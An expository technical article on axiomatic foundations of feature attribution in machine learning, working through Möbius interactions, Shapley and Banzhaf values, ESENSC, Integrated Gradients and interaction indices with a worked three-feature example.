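# Axioms for decomposing a model's output into explained effects, and the trade-offs between them

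## Masked inputs, interactions and what an axiom is

An explanation decomposition splits one output of a machine-learning model into parts and assigns each part to something in the input, such as a word, a group of words or a premise stated earlier in the prompt. Researchers use decompositions to find out which parts of an input a neural network relied on, because nobody can tell this by reading its millions or billions of numerical weights. The many existing methods disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features.

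No one has the true split to check these methods against, so the axiomatic approach is to state conditions that a split should meet and then work out which splits meet them.

### From a model to a value function

A model's input has n features, such as the words of a sentence. For any set T of these features, we can leave T visible, replace the rest with stand-ins, run the model and record a single score, v(T). Replacing features with stand-ins is called masking, and v is called the value function. It gives a score to each of the 2ⁿ possible sets, so ten features already require 1,024 runs. This is one reason why Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, pick ten words or phrases from a prompt instead of treating every word as a feature.

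Once v is defined, the mathematics uses only v and not the model, so every later result depends on the choices made in building v. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large family of explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to score, and how to summarize the scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives these choices an exact mathematical form. The classical axioms mostly constrain the summary, and they take the first two choices as given.

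A network cannot accept an input with a gap in it, so methods that mask features need a way to fill or close the gap. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces each masked variable with a baseline value, usually starting from the variable's average over the data. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the axioms of condition dependence and variable independence, replaces a masked word's embedding (the model's internal vector for the word) with a baseline embedding. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the text.

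Sarpong and Commey distinguish three general options for masked features: inserting a fixed reference value, averaging the output over reference values drawn without regard to the visible features, and averaging it over values that are likely given the visible features. The two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. None of these options is neutral, and it's hard to see what a neutral one would look like.

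Explaining an output also requires choosing how to score it. A language model assigns a probability p to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and Lou and colleagues record the log-odds of the token in question, log(p/(1−p)). A probability of 0.5 gives a log-odds of 0, while 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that log-odds suit a model that adds effects together because they can take any real value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. For longer outputs, they apply the same transformation to the probability of the whole response. *SPEX* (2025) instead uses the negative log-perplexity of the original output, which is its average log-probability per token.

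Whether two words interact depends on the scale used for the output as well as on the model. Suppose that two words each raise the log-odds from 0 to 2, and that together they raise it to 4. The words act independently on this scale. Converted to probabilities, the four scores are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, so the second word adds 0.38 on its own but only 0.10 once the first is visible. The interaction is therefore −0.28 on the probability scale.

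### Sharing an output among single features

A value function with three features is small enough to work through by hand. The scores in the second column are invented. The third column gives the interactions, which are derived in the next part.

| Visible features | v | I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
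| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 4 |

If we read these scores as log-odds, the model's next word has a probability of 0.5 when everything is masked and about 0.9999 on the full input.

An attribution is a number assigned to a single feature as its share of the output. Several rules for computing one look reasonable at first. One is to take the score of each feature alone. Another is to mask each feature in turn and record the drop from the full score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this rule as a baseline, called leave-one-out. A third is to average v over all the sets that contain the feature. Gevaert and Saeys discuss this rule to show its defects.

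| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Average over sets | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 11.5 |

The output to be shared is 9, but none of the three sums equals 9. The rules also give different answers on whether feature 3 matters. Axioms give us grounds for choosing between the rules or rejecting all of them.

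Attributions of this sort identify what influenced a model's answer, which can differ from what supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. If a model misreads a sentence in its prompt and so answers wrongly, that sentence is a contributive source of the answer, but there may be no corroborative source.

### AND interactions and Möbius inversion

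Feature 3 adds 4 to the output, but only when features 1 and 2 are both visible. A single number per feature can't represent this dependence, so we need interactions, which are effects assigned to sets of features.

The AND interaction I(S) is the effect that appears only when every feature in S is visible. Ren and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the network towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that effect. The order of an interaction is the number of features in S, so this one has order three.

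To compute the interactions, start with the smallest sets and keep subtracting. The empty set gets I(∅) = v(∅). A single feature gets what it adds to that, I(1) = v(1) − v(∅). A pair gets whatever its score contains beyond the smaller effects:

I(12) = v(12) − I(1) − I(2) − I(∅) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

The last term comes back with a plus sign because v(1) and v(2) both contain v(∅), and subtracting them removes it twice. The same bookkeeping for larger sets gives an alternating sum over all subsets T of S:

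I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over T ⊆ S.

In game theory, this quantity is called the Harsanyi dividend. The features are players, and v gives the worth of each coalition. *Four essays on the axiomatic method* (Ferrières, 2016) describes the dividend as roughly the intrinsic worth of a coalition after subtracting the intrinsic worth of all its sub-coalitions. In discrete mathematics, it is the Möbius transform of v.

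In the example, I(12) = 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, and

I(123) = 9 − 5 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 = 4.

Ren and colleagues prove a recursive property that gives a way to interpret the second result. With feature 3 visible throughout, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is 9 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 6. With feature 3 masked, it is 2. The third-order interaction is the difference, 4, which is how much feature 3 changes the interaction between the other two.

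These effects rebuild every masked score. When only features 1 and 2 are visible, the triggered effects are 1, 2 and 2, and they sum to v(12) = 5. With all three visible, the 4 joins in and the sum is 9. This holds for any value function, and no other assignment of AND effects achieves it. The claim to prove is that the equations

v(T) = Σ J(S), summed over S ⊆ T, for every set T

have exactly one solution J, and that this solution is I.

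We prove the first half by induction on the size of T. For T = ∅, the equation is J(∅) = v(∅), which determines J(∅). If the equations have fixed J on every proper subset of T, then J(T) is the only unknown in the equation for T, and the equation determines it. So there is exactly one solution.

For the second half, put I into the right-hand side and collect the terms that contain v(L), for some fixed L ⊆ T. Write d = |T| − |L|. The sets S that lie between L and T contribute v(L) with alternating signs, and there are "d choose m" of them with m features more than L. The coefficient of v(L) is therefore

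Σ (d choose m)(−1)^m, summed over m from 0 to d, which equals (1 − 1)^d.

This is 0 whenever L is smaller than T, and 1 when L = T. Only v(T) survives, which completes the proof.

Ren and colleagues give essentially this argument for neural networks. *shapiq* (2024) calls the ability to rebuild v the "recovery property", and likewise presents the Möbius interactions as the only measure that has it. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) gives a linear-algebra version, in which the functions that equal 1 when all of S is visible and 0 otherwise form a basis, and the numbers I(S) are the coordinates of v in that basis.

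The theorem holds for every v, including a table of 2ⁿ random numbers, so an exact match between interactions and masked outputs is not evidence that the network combines words in this way. Evidence would have to come from something the theorem doesn't guarantee, such as only a few interactions being large.

The uniqueness also depends on the AND trigger. *SPEX* expands v in parity functions, which depend on whether the number of visible features in a set is odd or even, and that expansion is just as exact. In its usual scaling, it gives feature 3 alone in the example a coefficient of size 0.5, while the AND interaction for that feature is 0. Lou and colleagues combine AND interactions with OR interactions, which switch on when at least one feature in the set is visible, so the decomposition is no longer unique.

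### What an axiom is

The word "axiom" here takes its meaning from the economics of voting and fair division. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) write in *What's in an axiom?* that an axiom is "obviously true" to a logician and "obviously desirable" to a social choice theorist. For decompositions, an axiom is a condition that every admissible decomposition must satisfy for all models in a stated class. Its proponents have to argue for it, and others may reasonably reject it.

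The efficiency axiom requires the parts to add up to the output minus the fully masked output. In the example that is 9 − 0 = 9, so all three rules of thumb fail. The dummy axiom requires that a feature which never interacts with others receive exactly its own effect. Feature 3 does interact with the others, because I(123) = 4. If v(123) were 5 instead of 9, feature 3 would never change any score, and its attribution would have to be 0. Averaging over sets would still give it (0 + 1 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2, so that rule also breaks the dummy axiom.

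Ferrières separates punctual axioms, which restrict the answer for one game at a time, from relational axioms, which compare the answers for two games. Efficiency is punctual. Linearity is relational because, if one model's scores are the sums of two other models' scores, its explanation must be the sum of theirs. One value function can be enough to show that a method violates a punctual axiom, but showing that it violates a relational axiom takes at least two.

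The class of games for which the axioms are stated also matters. Ferrières notes that a set of axioms may single out one rule on a narrow class of games but not on the class of all games, or the reverse.

Endriss and Schmidtlein suggest thinking of an axiom as the set of all rules that satisfy it. Imposing several axioms then means taking the overlap of their sets. One can ask whether the overlap is empty, whether it contains only one rule, and whether it would grow if an axiom were dropped. These questions are closely related to consistency, completeness and independence, the classic questions about axiom systems in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Axiomatic method*.

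Producing one rule that satisfies all the axioms shows that they are compatible, but the rule may be uninformative. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) works out which combinations of its axioms are compatible for explanations of the form "the decision would have changed if this had been different". Some of the explainers it uses to prove compatibility satisfy the axioms but return the same thing for every query, and so give the user no information.

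A characterization is a proof that exactly one decomposition, or one stated family of decompositions, satisfies a given set of axioms. The best-known example is the characterization of the Shapley value, a rule for attributions. However, Gevaert and Saeys point out that several methods can satisfy the same supposedly defining axioms and still contradict one another in practice.

A rule that breaks one axiom but satisfies all the others shows that the axiom is needed. *ESENSC* (2026) gives such a rule for each of the five axioms behind its attribution rule. One gives each feature a base amount and leaves the remainder unassigned, which breaks only efficiency. Another divides the remainder equally among all features, including those that never change the score, which breaks only the requirement that such features get zero.

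Replacing an axiom can matter as much as dropping one. Ferrières cites a result showing that replacing one axiom in a standard characterization of the Shapley value produces the rule that divides the total equally, which would give each feature 3 in the example.

Proofs, counterexamples and experiments support different kinds of conclusions about these questions. A uniqueness proof shows that only one decomposition satisfies the axioms for a given v, but gives no reason to accept the axioms or the choice of v. An impossibility proof shows that no decomposition satisfies all the axioms on the stated class, but not which axiom to give up. A counterexample, a single case worked out in full, can refute a general claim about an axiom, though it can't show how often the problem arises in practice. An experiment can show how a decomposition behaves on the models and prompts tested, which may refute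 a claim about all models but can't prove one.

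## Uniqueness proofs for scores given to single features

None of the three rules of thumb satisfied efficiency on the three-feature example. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies efficiency and three other axioms. His rule, the Shapley value, gives the amount each player in a cooperative game should expect to receive. Researchers now apply it to features, most often through a method called SHAP.

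### Shapley's axioms and proof

Write N for the set of all features. Applied to attributions, the axioms are:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score receives 0.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

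The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms, because its version of efficiency also covers null players. If the features outside a set T never affect the score, the values assigned to the features in T must sum to v(T), and the other features get zero.

The proof starts with unanimity games. For a set S, the unanimity game u_S is the value function that equals 1 when every feature in S is visible and 0 otherwise. We already know that the AND interactions rebuild every masked score, which means v is the sum of the games I(S)·u_S.

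Take one of these games, c·u_S, where S is not empty. Features outside S never change the score, so they get 0. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. Efficiency makes those amounts add up to c, so each member gets c/|S|. The constant term I(∅) gives nothing to anyone, since no feature changes it. Additivity then fixes the answer for v itself:

φ(i) = Σ I(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

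So at most one rule satisfies the axioms, and this one satisfies all four. It distributes every interaction except I(∅) in full, and those interactions sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the scores do too. Every interaction that contains a null player is 0, so a null player scores 0. Interchangeable features belong to matching interactions of equal size, so they get equal scores. The interactions of a sum of two games are the sums of their interactions, so the scores also add.

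In the example, the nonzero interactions are I(1) = 1, I(2) = 2, I(12) = 2 and I(123) = 4. Feature 1 gets 1 + 2/2 + 4/3 = 3.33, feature 2 gets 2 + 2/2 + 4/3 = 4.33, and feature 3 gets 4/3 = 1.33. The scores sum to 9, as efficiency requires.

Another way to compute the same numbers is to start with every feature masked, unmask the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in the score when it appears. Each feature's credit is then averaged over all possible orders of unmasking.

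| Order of unmasking | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

The two calculations agree because an interaction I(S) enters the score when the last member of S becomes visible. Each member of S comes last in 1/|S| of the orders, so averaging over the orders divides I(S) equally among them.

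This proof relies most heavily on additivity, which is probably the hardest of the four axioms to defend. Additivity makes sense for a model that averages the outputs of several smaller models. It is less clear why the explanation of a single network should depend on how we would explain the unanimity games, which are not trained models. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that, for a given game v, uniqueness only requires the axioms to hold on the subgames of v, in which some features stay masked throughout, and on the games we get by adding and subtracting these subgames. Someone explaining one prediction therefore doesn't have to accept the axioms for every other model.

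### Young's theorem: the same rule without additivity

Uniqueness can also be proved without additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper whose theorem is usually cited from a 1985 article, keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a feature adds at least as much to every set in game v as in game w, its attribution in v must be at least as large as in w.

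If a feature adds the same amounts in both games, the axiom applies in both directions, so the feature's two attributions must be equal. The proof uses only this part of strong monotonicity. In the example, feature 3 adds 0 to the empty set, 0 to {1}, 0 to {2} and 4 to {1, 2}. It adds the same amounts in the game 4·u_{123}, where all three features are interchangeable, so the 4 must be split equally and each feature gets 1.33. Feature 3 therefore gets 1.33 in the original game too.

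The general argument is an induction on the number of sets with nonzero interactions. If feature i is missing from at least one of these sets, deleting every interaction that does not contain i leaves what i adds to each set unchanged, and the scores for the smaller game are already known by induction. Any features that belong to all of the sets are interchangeable, so they share equally whatever efficiency leaves for them. Each step gives the Shapley value. Young's own version is a little more complicated because he allowed only games in which separate groups never lose by joining.

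Strong monotonicity is easier to motivate than additivity, since it only requires that a feature with larger effects not get a smaller score. Young's theorem therefore gives people who see no point in adding models together a reason to use the Shapley value, though they still have to accept efficiency and symmetry.

### Giving up efficiency: the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of what a feature adds to each set of the other features. In the example, feature 1 adds 1, 3, 1 and 7, so its value is 3. Feature 2 has a value of 4 and feature 3 has a value of 1. The three values sum to 8, which is 1 less than the output to be explained.

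To derive this rule, we have to replace efficiency in Shapley's list with another axiom, because without efficiency the members of S could receive any equal amounts in the game c·u_S. One possible replacement is a merging axiom, which requires that when we treat two features as one, the merged feature receives the sum of their attributions. Let a(s) be what each member of S gets in c·u_S when S has s members. Merging two members of S leaves s − 1, so a(s−1) = 2·a(s). The full dummy axiom gives a(1) = c, so a(s) = c/2^(s−1). Additivity then extends this result to all games, as before. In the example, the missing 1 comes from the third-order interaction of 4, because each of the three features receives only a quarter of it.

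Merging matters for text, where a researcher has to decide whether "New York" is one feature or two. If we merge features 1 and 2, the pair's Banzhaf value is 7, the sum of their separate values, 3 and 4. The pair's Shapley value is also 7, but the separate Shapley values sum to 7.67. Merging can still change the Banzhaf values of other features, as it does here for feature 3, whose value rises from 1 to 2.

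### Giving up symmetry: asymmetric Shapley values

Without symmetry, the other axioms still require the shares of the members of S to add up to c in the game c·u_S, but they don't limit how unequal those shares can be. Asymmetric Shapley values set the shares by taking a weighted average over the orders in which features are unmasked. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, examine a weighting that allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. Under this weighting, if two features carry identical information and one causes the other, the cause gets all the credit.

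The choice of orders makes a large difference in our example:

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 9 |
| Banzhaf value | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Asymmetric, feature 3 first | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Asymmetric, feature 3 last | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Putting feature 3 first, as if it were the root cause, reduces its attribution to 0, because in any one order the last member of a set receives the set's whole interaction. When two features duplicate each other, their interaction is negative and lowers the later feature's attribution, which is what the method's users want. When the features reinforce each other, the interaction is positive and raises the later feature's attribution.

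Kelen and colleagues give several examples of this problem. In one, X₁ and X₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the target is (2X₁ + 2X₂)². The two variables play identical roles, but if credit is the reduction in the target's variance and X₁ comes first, X₁ gets 32 and X₂ gets 96. If the target is instead the product X₁X₂, X₂ gets all the credit. Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method is not always reliable for finding root causes, and they recommend using it with generalized additive models, which add up separate functions of each feature and so leave out the interactions that cause the problem.

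### ESENSC and the independence of axioms

Computing exact Shapley values requires all 2ⁿ masked scores. The attribution rule ESENSC is designed to satisfy a set of axioms with far fewer. It first gives each feature a base amount, the average of how much the feature adds to the score when everything else is masked and how much the score drops when only that feature is masked. The base amounts usually don't sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the rule divides the difference equally among the features for which at least one of these two numbers is nonzero. This takes 2n + 2 scores, or 42 instead of 1,048,576 for twenty features.

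*ESENSC* characterizes the rule by efficiency, the null player axiom and three others:

- Restricted differential marginality: suppose that the gap between what features i and j add is the same in two games. The gap between their attributions must then also be the same, provided that both features are active and that the two games have the same active features.
- Pairwise interaction splitting: if a game has no interactions above order two, each feature gets its own effect plus half of every pair interaction it belongs to.
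- Information parsimony: at most 2n + 2 of the masked scores may influence the attributions.

The proof for four or more features first shows that the axioms other than parsimony force the result to depend on the 2n + 2 scores with no features, one feature, all but one feature or all features visible. Parsimony allows no more than 2n + 2 scores to matter, so no other score can have any influence. If the base amounts already have the right sum, we can build a game that has the same 2n + 2 scores but no interactions above order two, and pairwise interaction splitting gives the answer. If there is a remainder, we subtract it from v(N) and from every score with all but one feature visible. The base amounts stay the same and now have the right sum. Restricted differential marginality then implies that the active features all need the same correction in the original game, and efficiency determines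 its size. Inactive features get 0, because some game with the same 2n + 2 scores makes them null players.

*ESENSC* shows that none of the five axioms is redundant by giving the five rival rules mentioned earlier, each of which breaks only one axiom. The example below applies these rules to an invented game with five features. Features 1, 2 and 3 have a joint interaction of 12, feature 4 always adds 8, and feature 5 does nothing.

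| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESENSC | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 20 | none |
| Base amounts only | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 26 | efficiency |
| Remainder divided among all features | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.8 | −1.2 | 20 | null player |
| Remainder divided in proportion to feature number | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 0 | 20 | restricted differential marginality |
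| Total divided equally among active features | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 | pairwise interaction splitting |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | information parsimony |

The table shows every violation except that of pairwise interaction splitting, which does not apply to this game because the game has a third-order interaction. That violation appears in a game whose only two active features have separate effects of 1 and 3, because equal division gives each feature 2.

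In the table, feature 4 adds 8 to every set and interacts with no other feature, but ESENSC gives it only 6.5. So the rule breaks the full dummy axiom, although it satisfies the null player axiom. It also breaks additivity, because applying it separately to the joint interaction and to feature 4's effect, then adding the results, would give 4, 4, 4, 8 and 0. *ESENSC* includes a game in which unmasking a feature never lowers any score, but the rule still assigns that feature −0.05.

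With three features, 2n + 2 equals 2ⁿ, so parsimony excludes nothing and the Shapley value also satisfies all five axioms. With four or more, the theorem covers only games that have at least one active feature, and no rule satisfies the five axioms on the class of all games. Suppose a model's score is 1 whenever at least two of four words are visible, and 0 otherwise. Masking or showing one word doesn't change the score when the other three are all masked or all visible, so ESENSC is undefined, although the Shapley value gives each word 0.25.

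In tests on housing and credit data, ESENSC's attributions stayed close to the exact Shapley values. I think this is a better argument for using it than information parsimony, which limits computation but gives no reason to think the attributions describe the model well.

### Continuous inputs and Integrated Gradients

So far a feature has been either visible or masked. Pixels and word embeddings can also take values in between, and Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, makes use of them. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and along the way it adds up how strongly the model's output F responds to each feature:

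IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The formula comes from a cost-sharing method based on *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the axiomatic approach to games with infinitely many players.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, list the axioms proposed for integrated gradients in 2017. Four of them are continuous versions of Shapley's axioms: completeness (another name for efficiency), linearity, null player and symmetry. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.

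The 2017 paper argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. It first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the null player axiom. A path method does the same calculation as Integrated Gradients, but can follow any route from baseline to input. The paper then claimed that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients follows, is the only route that respects symmetry. It acknowledged that the Shapley value, which averages over many routes, also satisfies the axioms, but set it aside because it required too much computation.

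Lundstrom and colleagues found that the uniqueness claim for path methods rests on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also admits paths that double back, which the original theorem excluded.

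Suppose F = x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the route between them raises x₁ to 2, then raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to 1. Feature 1 gets 0 from the first step, because x₂ is 0, and −1 from the last. Feature 2 gets 2. The attributions sum to the correct total of 1, but feature 1's is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers F in this range.

To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values, no attribution may be negative. For models with continuous derivatives, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the null player axiom and this new axiom if and only if it is an average of path methods whose paths never double back. They also extend the result to many networks whose outputs have sharp corners.

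This still leaves many methods, and symmetry alone does not select the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that symmetry only restricts the route when two features have equal baselines and equal values. A method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They fix this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can then rescale any problem so that every feature goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry forces the rescaled route to be the diagonal, which remains a straight line when we convert back to the original units.

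That repair assumes a method with a single route, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness without assuming any route. One of their proofs uses symmetric monotonicity, a continuous axiom related to Young's that compares the effects of different features across models. For models with smooth (real-analytic) outputs, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness, linearity and the null player axiom.

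With stronger axioms, the uniqueness claim holds, but for a different rule from Shapley's. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the difference with the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value divides the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁, because x₁ makes up 100 of the product's 101 factors. They consider the equal split naive, but that depends on the question. Masking either feature would reduce the output to zero, so an equal split may suit a question about masking.

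The two rules agree on polynomials in which no variable appears more than once in any product. The three-feature example extends to partly visible features as x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃. Integrated Gradients divides each product equally among its variables, so it gives 3.33, 4.33 and 1.33 again. A real network may not follow this polynomial when features are partly visible, and the two rules can then give different scores.

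*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) connects the Shapley value to Integrated Gradients. It divides each feature's move from baseline to input into small steps, treats the steps as players, and uses the Shapley value to share out each interaction among them. With one step per feature, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. As the steps get smaller, it approaches Integrated Gradients. On a data set of German credit applications, dividing the moves into steps changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. The one-step and many-step versions both satisfy Shapley's four axioms, each for its own set of players, so the axioms don't determine which version to use.

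### Do people accept the axioms?

People often recommend the Shapley value as a fair division. To test whether its axioms match what people consider fair, de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people to divide money among three others. Each decider saw seven games, which specified how much every pair of recipients and the full group could earn, and no recipient could earn anything alone. The deciders' own pay did not depend on how they divided the money.

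The experiment had three versions. In one, the recipients earned their contributions by answering quiz questions, and in another they received them at random. The third used hypothetical musicians who could perform as duos or as a trio. The deciders had to hand out the full amount, so the experiment imposed efficiency and couldn't test it. De Clippel and Rozen left out of the analysis twelve deciders who divided the money unequally even in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable.

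On average, the choices satisfied symmetry and came close to additivity, with statistically significant departures in 3 of 18 comparisons. They clearly violated the null player axiom. In one game, the first two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing to any group, yet the third received an average of $11.34 in the quiz version and $13.00 in the random version. The musician who added nothing got about $95 out of $600.

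For three-player games like these, de Clippel and Rozen prove that efficiency, symmetry and additivity allow only mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split. Such a mixture fitted the average choices well, with a weight on the Shapley value of 0.368 in the quiz version, 0.369 in the random version and 0.613 for the musicians. But the support for additivity may be specific to the games de Clippel and Rozen chose. In later crowdsourced experiments where single players could also earn money, people's choices violated additivity as well.

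I don't think this experiment is much of an argument against the null player axiom for explanations. Recipients may deserve some money just for being there, but there is no reason to credit a word with part of a model's output if it never changes that output. The experiment does undermine the idea that the Shapley value is what people mean by fairness, so anyone who uses it for explanations needs a different reason.

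### Matching the axioms to the question

Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest using the more specialized axioms to decide when Integrated Gradients is appropriate. Even then, a uniqueness proof assumes a masking rule, and complete and linear methods also have limits.

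The right score for feature 3 in the example depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to delete that word from the prompt needs the leave-one-out score of 4, because the output would fall by that much. Someone asking whether the word has any effect by itself needs the score it gets on its own, which is 0. Someone who wants to divide the whole output among the words, and has no reason to treat interacting words differently, can use the Shapley value of 1.33. Shapley's theorem rules out other scores only for this last purpose, because the first two don't require scores that add up to the total output of 9.

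## Uniqueness proofs for interactions between features

The Shapley value gives feature 3 a score of 1.33, which doesn't show that feature 3 matters only when features 1 and 2 are both visible. The AND interactions do show this, but they require a list of 2ⁿ entries, or 1,024 for ten features. An interaction index is a compromise between the two, a rule that scores single features and small groups up to a maximum size called the top order. With ten features and a top order of two, the list has 55 entries.

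*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) scored pairs of words for a network that classifies film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", a pair effect from the negation was 0.778 of the total change in the score. Researchers now use interaction indices on language models and on models that match images with text (*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, 2026).

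### Why Shapley's axioms leave a choice

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) sets out natural versions of all four of Shapley's axioms for groups of features. Linearity carries over unchanged. Symmetry requires two interchangeable features to have equal scores, both alone and when each is grouped with the same other features. The dummy axiom gives a score of 0 to every group containing a feature that never changes v. Efficiency requires the scores of all groups, including single features, to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

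Shapley's proof fails with these versions of the axioms. Consider the third-order interaction from the example, the game 4·u_{123}, with a top order of two. By symmetry, each single feature gets the same amount x and each pair gets the same amount y. Efficiency then requires 3x + 3y = 4, and symmetry gives no second equation because it never relates a feature to a pair. The solutions include x = 1.33 and y = 0, x = 0 and y = 1.33, and x = −0.67 and y = 2. Linearity extends any of these choices to all games. The same freedom exists for every interaction of two or more features, so infinitely many indices satisfy the axioms. With a top order of one, there is no y, so the equation determines x.

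In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) showed that under linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, without efficiency, the score of a pair must be a weighted sum of how strongly the two features interact in each context. A context is a set of other visible features. The weights may depend only on the sizes of the sets involved.

In the example, features 1 and 2 interact with strength 2 when feature 3 is masked and 6 when it is visible. For the pair 13, the strength is 0 when feature 2 is masked and 4 when it is visible, and the pair 23 has the same strengths when feature 1 is masked or visible. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, give further axioms under which the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the score is a weighted average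 of the strengths. For our pairs, this leaves one number to choose, the weight on the context where the third feature is visible. This weight is 0 for the AND interaction, which gives the pair 12 a score of 2, and 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 for the indices below.

### The Shapley interaction index and the recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens determine the weights with a recursive axiom. For any feature j in a group, the group's interaction must equal the interaction of the remaining features when j is always visible, minus their interaction when j is always masked. For a pair, this is the difference between two Shapley values of one feature. If feature 2 is always visible, feature 1 adds 3 when it comes before feature 3 and 7 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. If feature 2 is always masked, feature 1 always adds 1. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is therefore 5 −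 1 = 4, and the same calculation gives 2 for each of the other pairs.

Grabisch and Roubens prove that only one index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the recursive axiom while giving single features their Shapley values. This is the Shapley interaction index. In terms of AND interactions, it is

Σ I(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all sets T that contain S.

Under the recursive axiom, how we value single features determines how we value their interactions. Starting the recursion from the Banzhaf value produces the Banzhaf interaction index, while starting from what each feature adds on its own produces the AND interactions. Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom does little except ensure uniqueness, and Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made".

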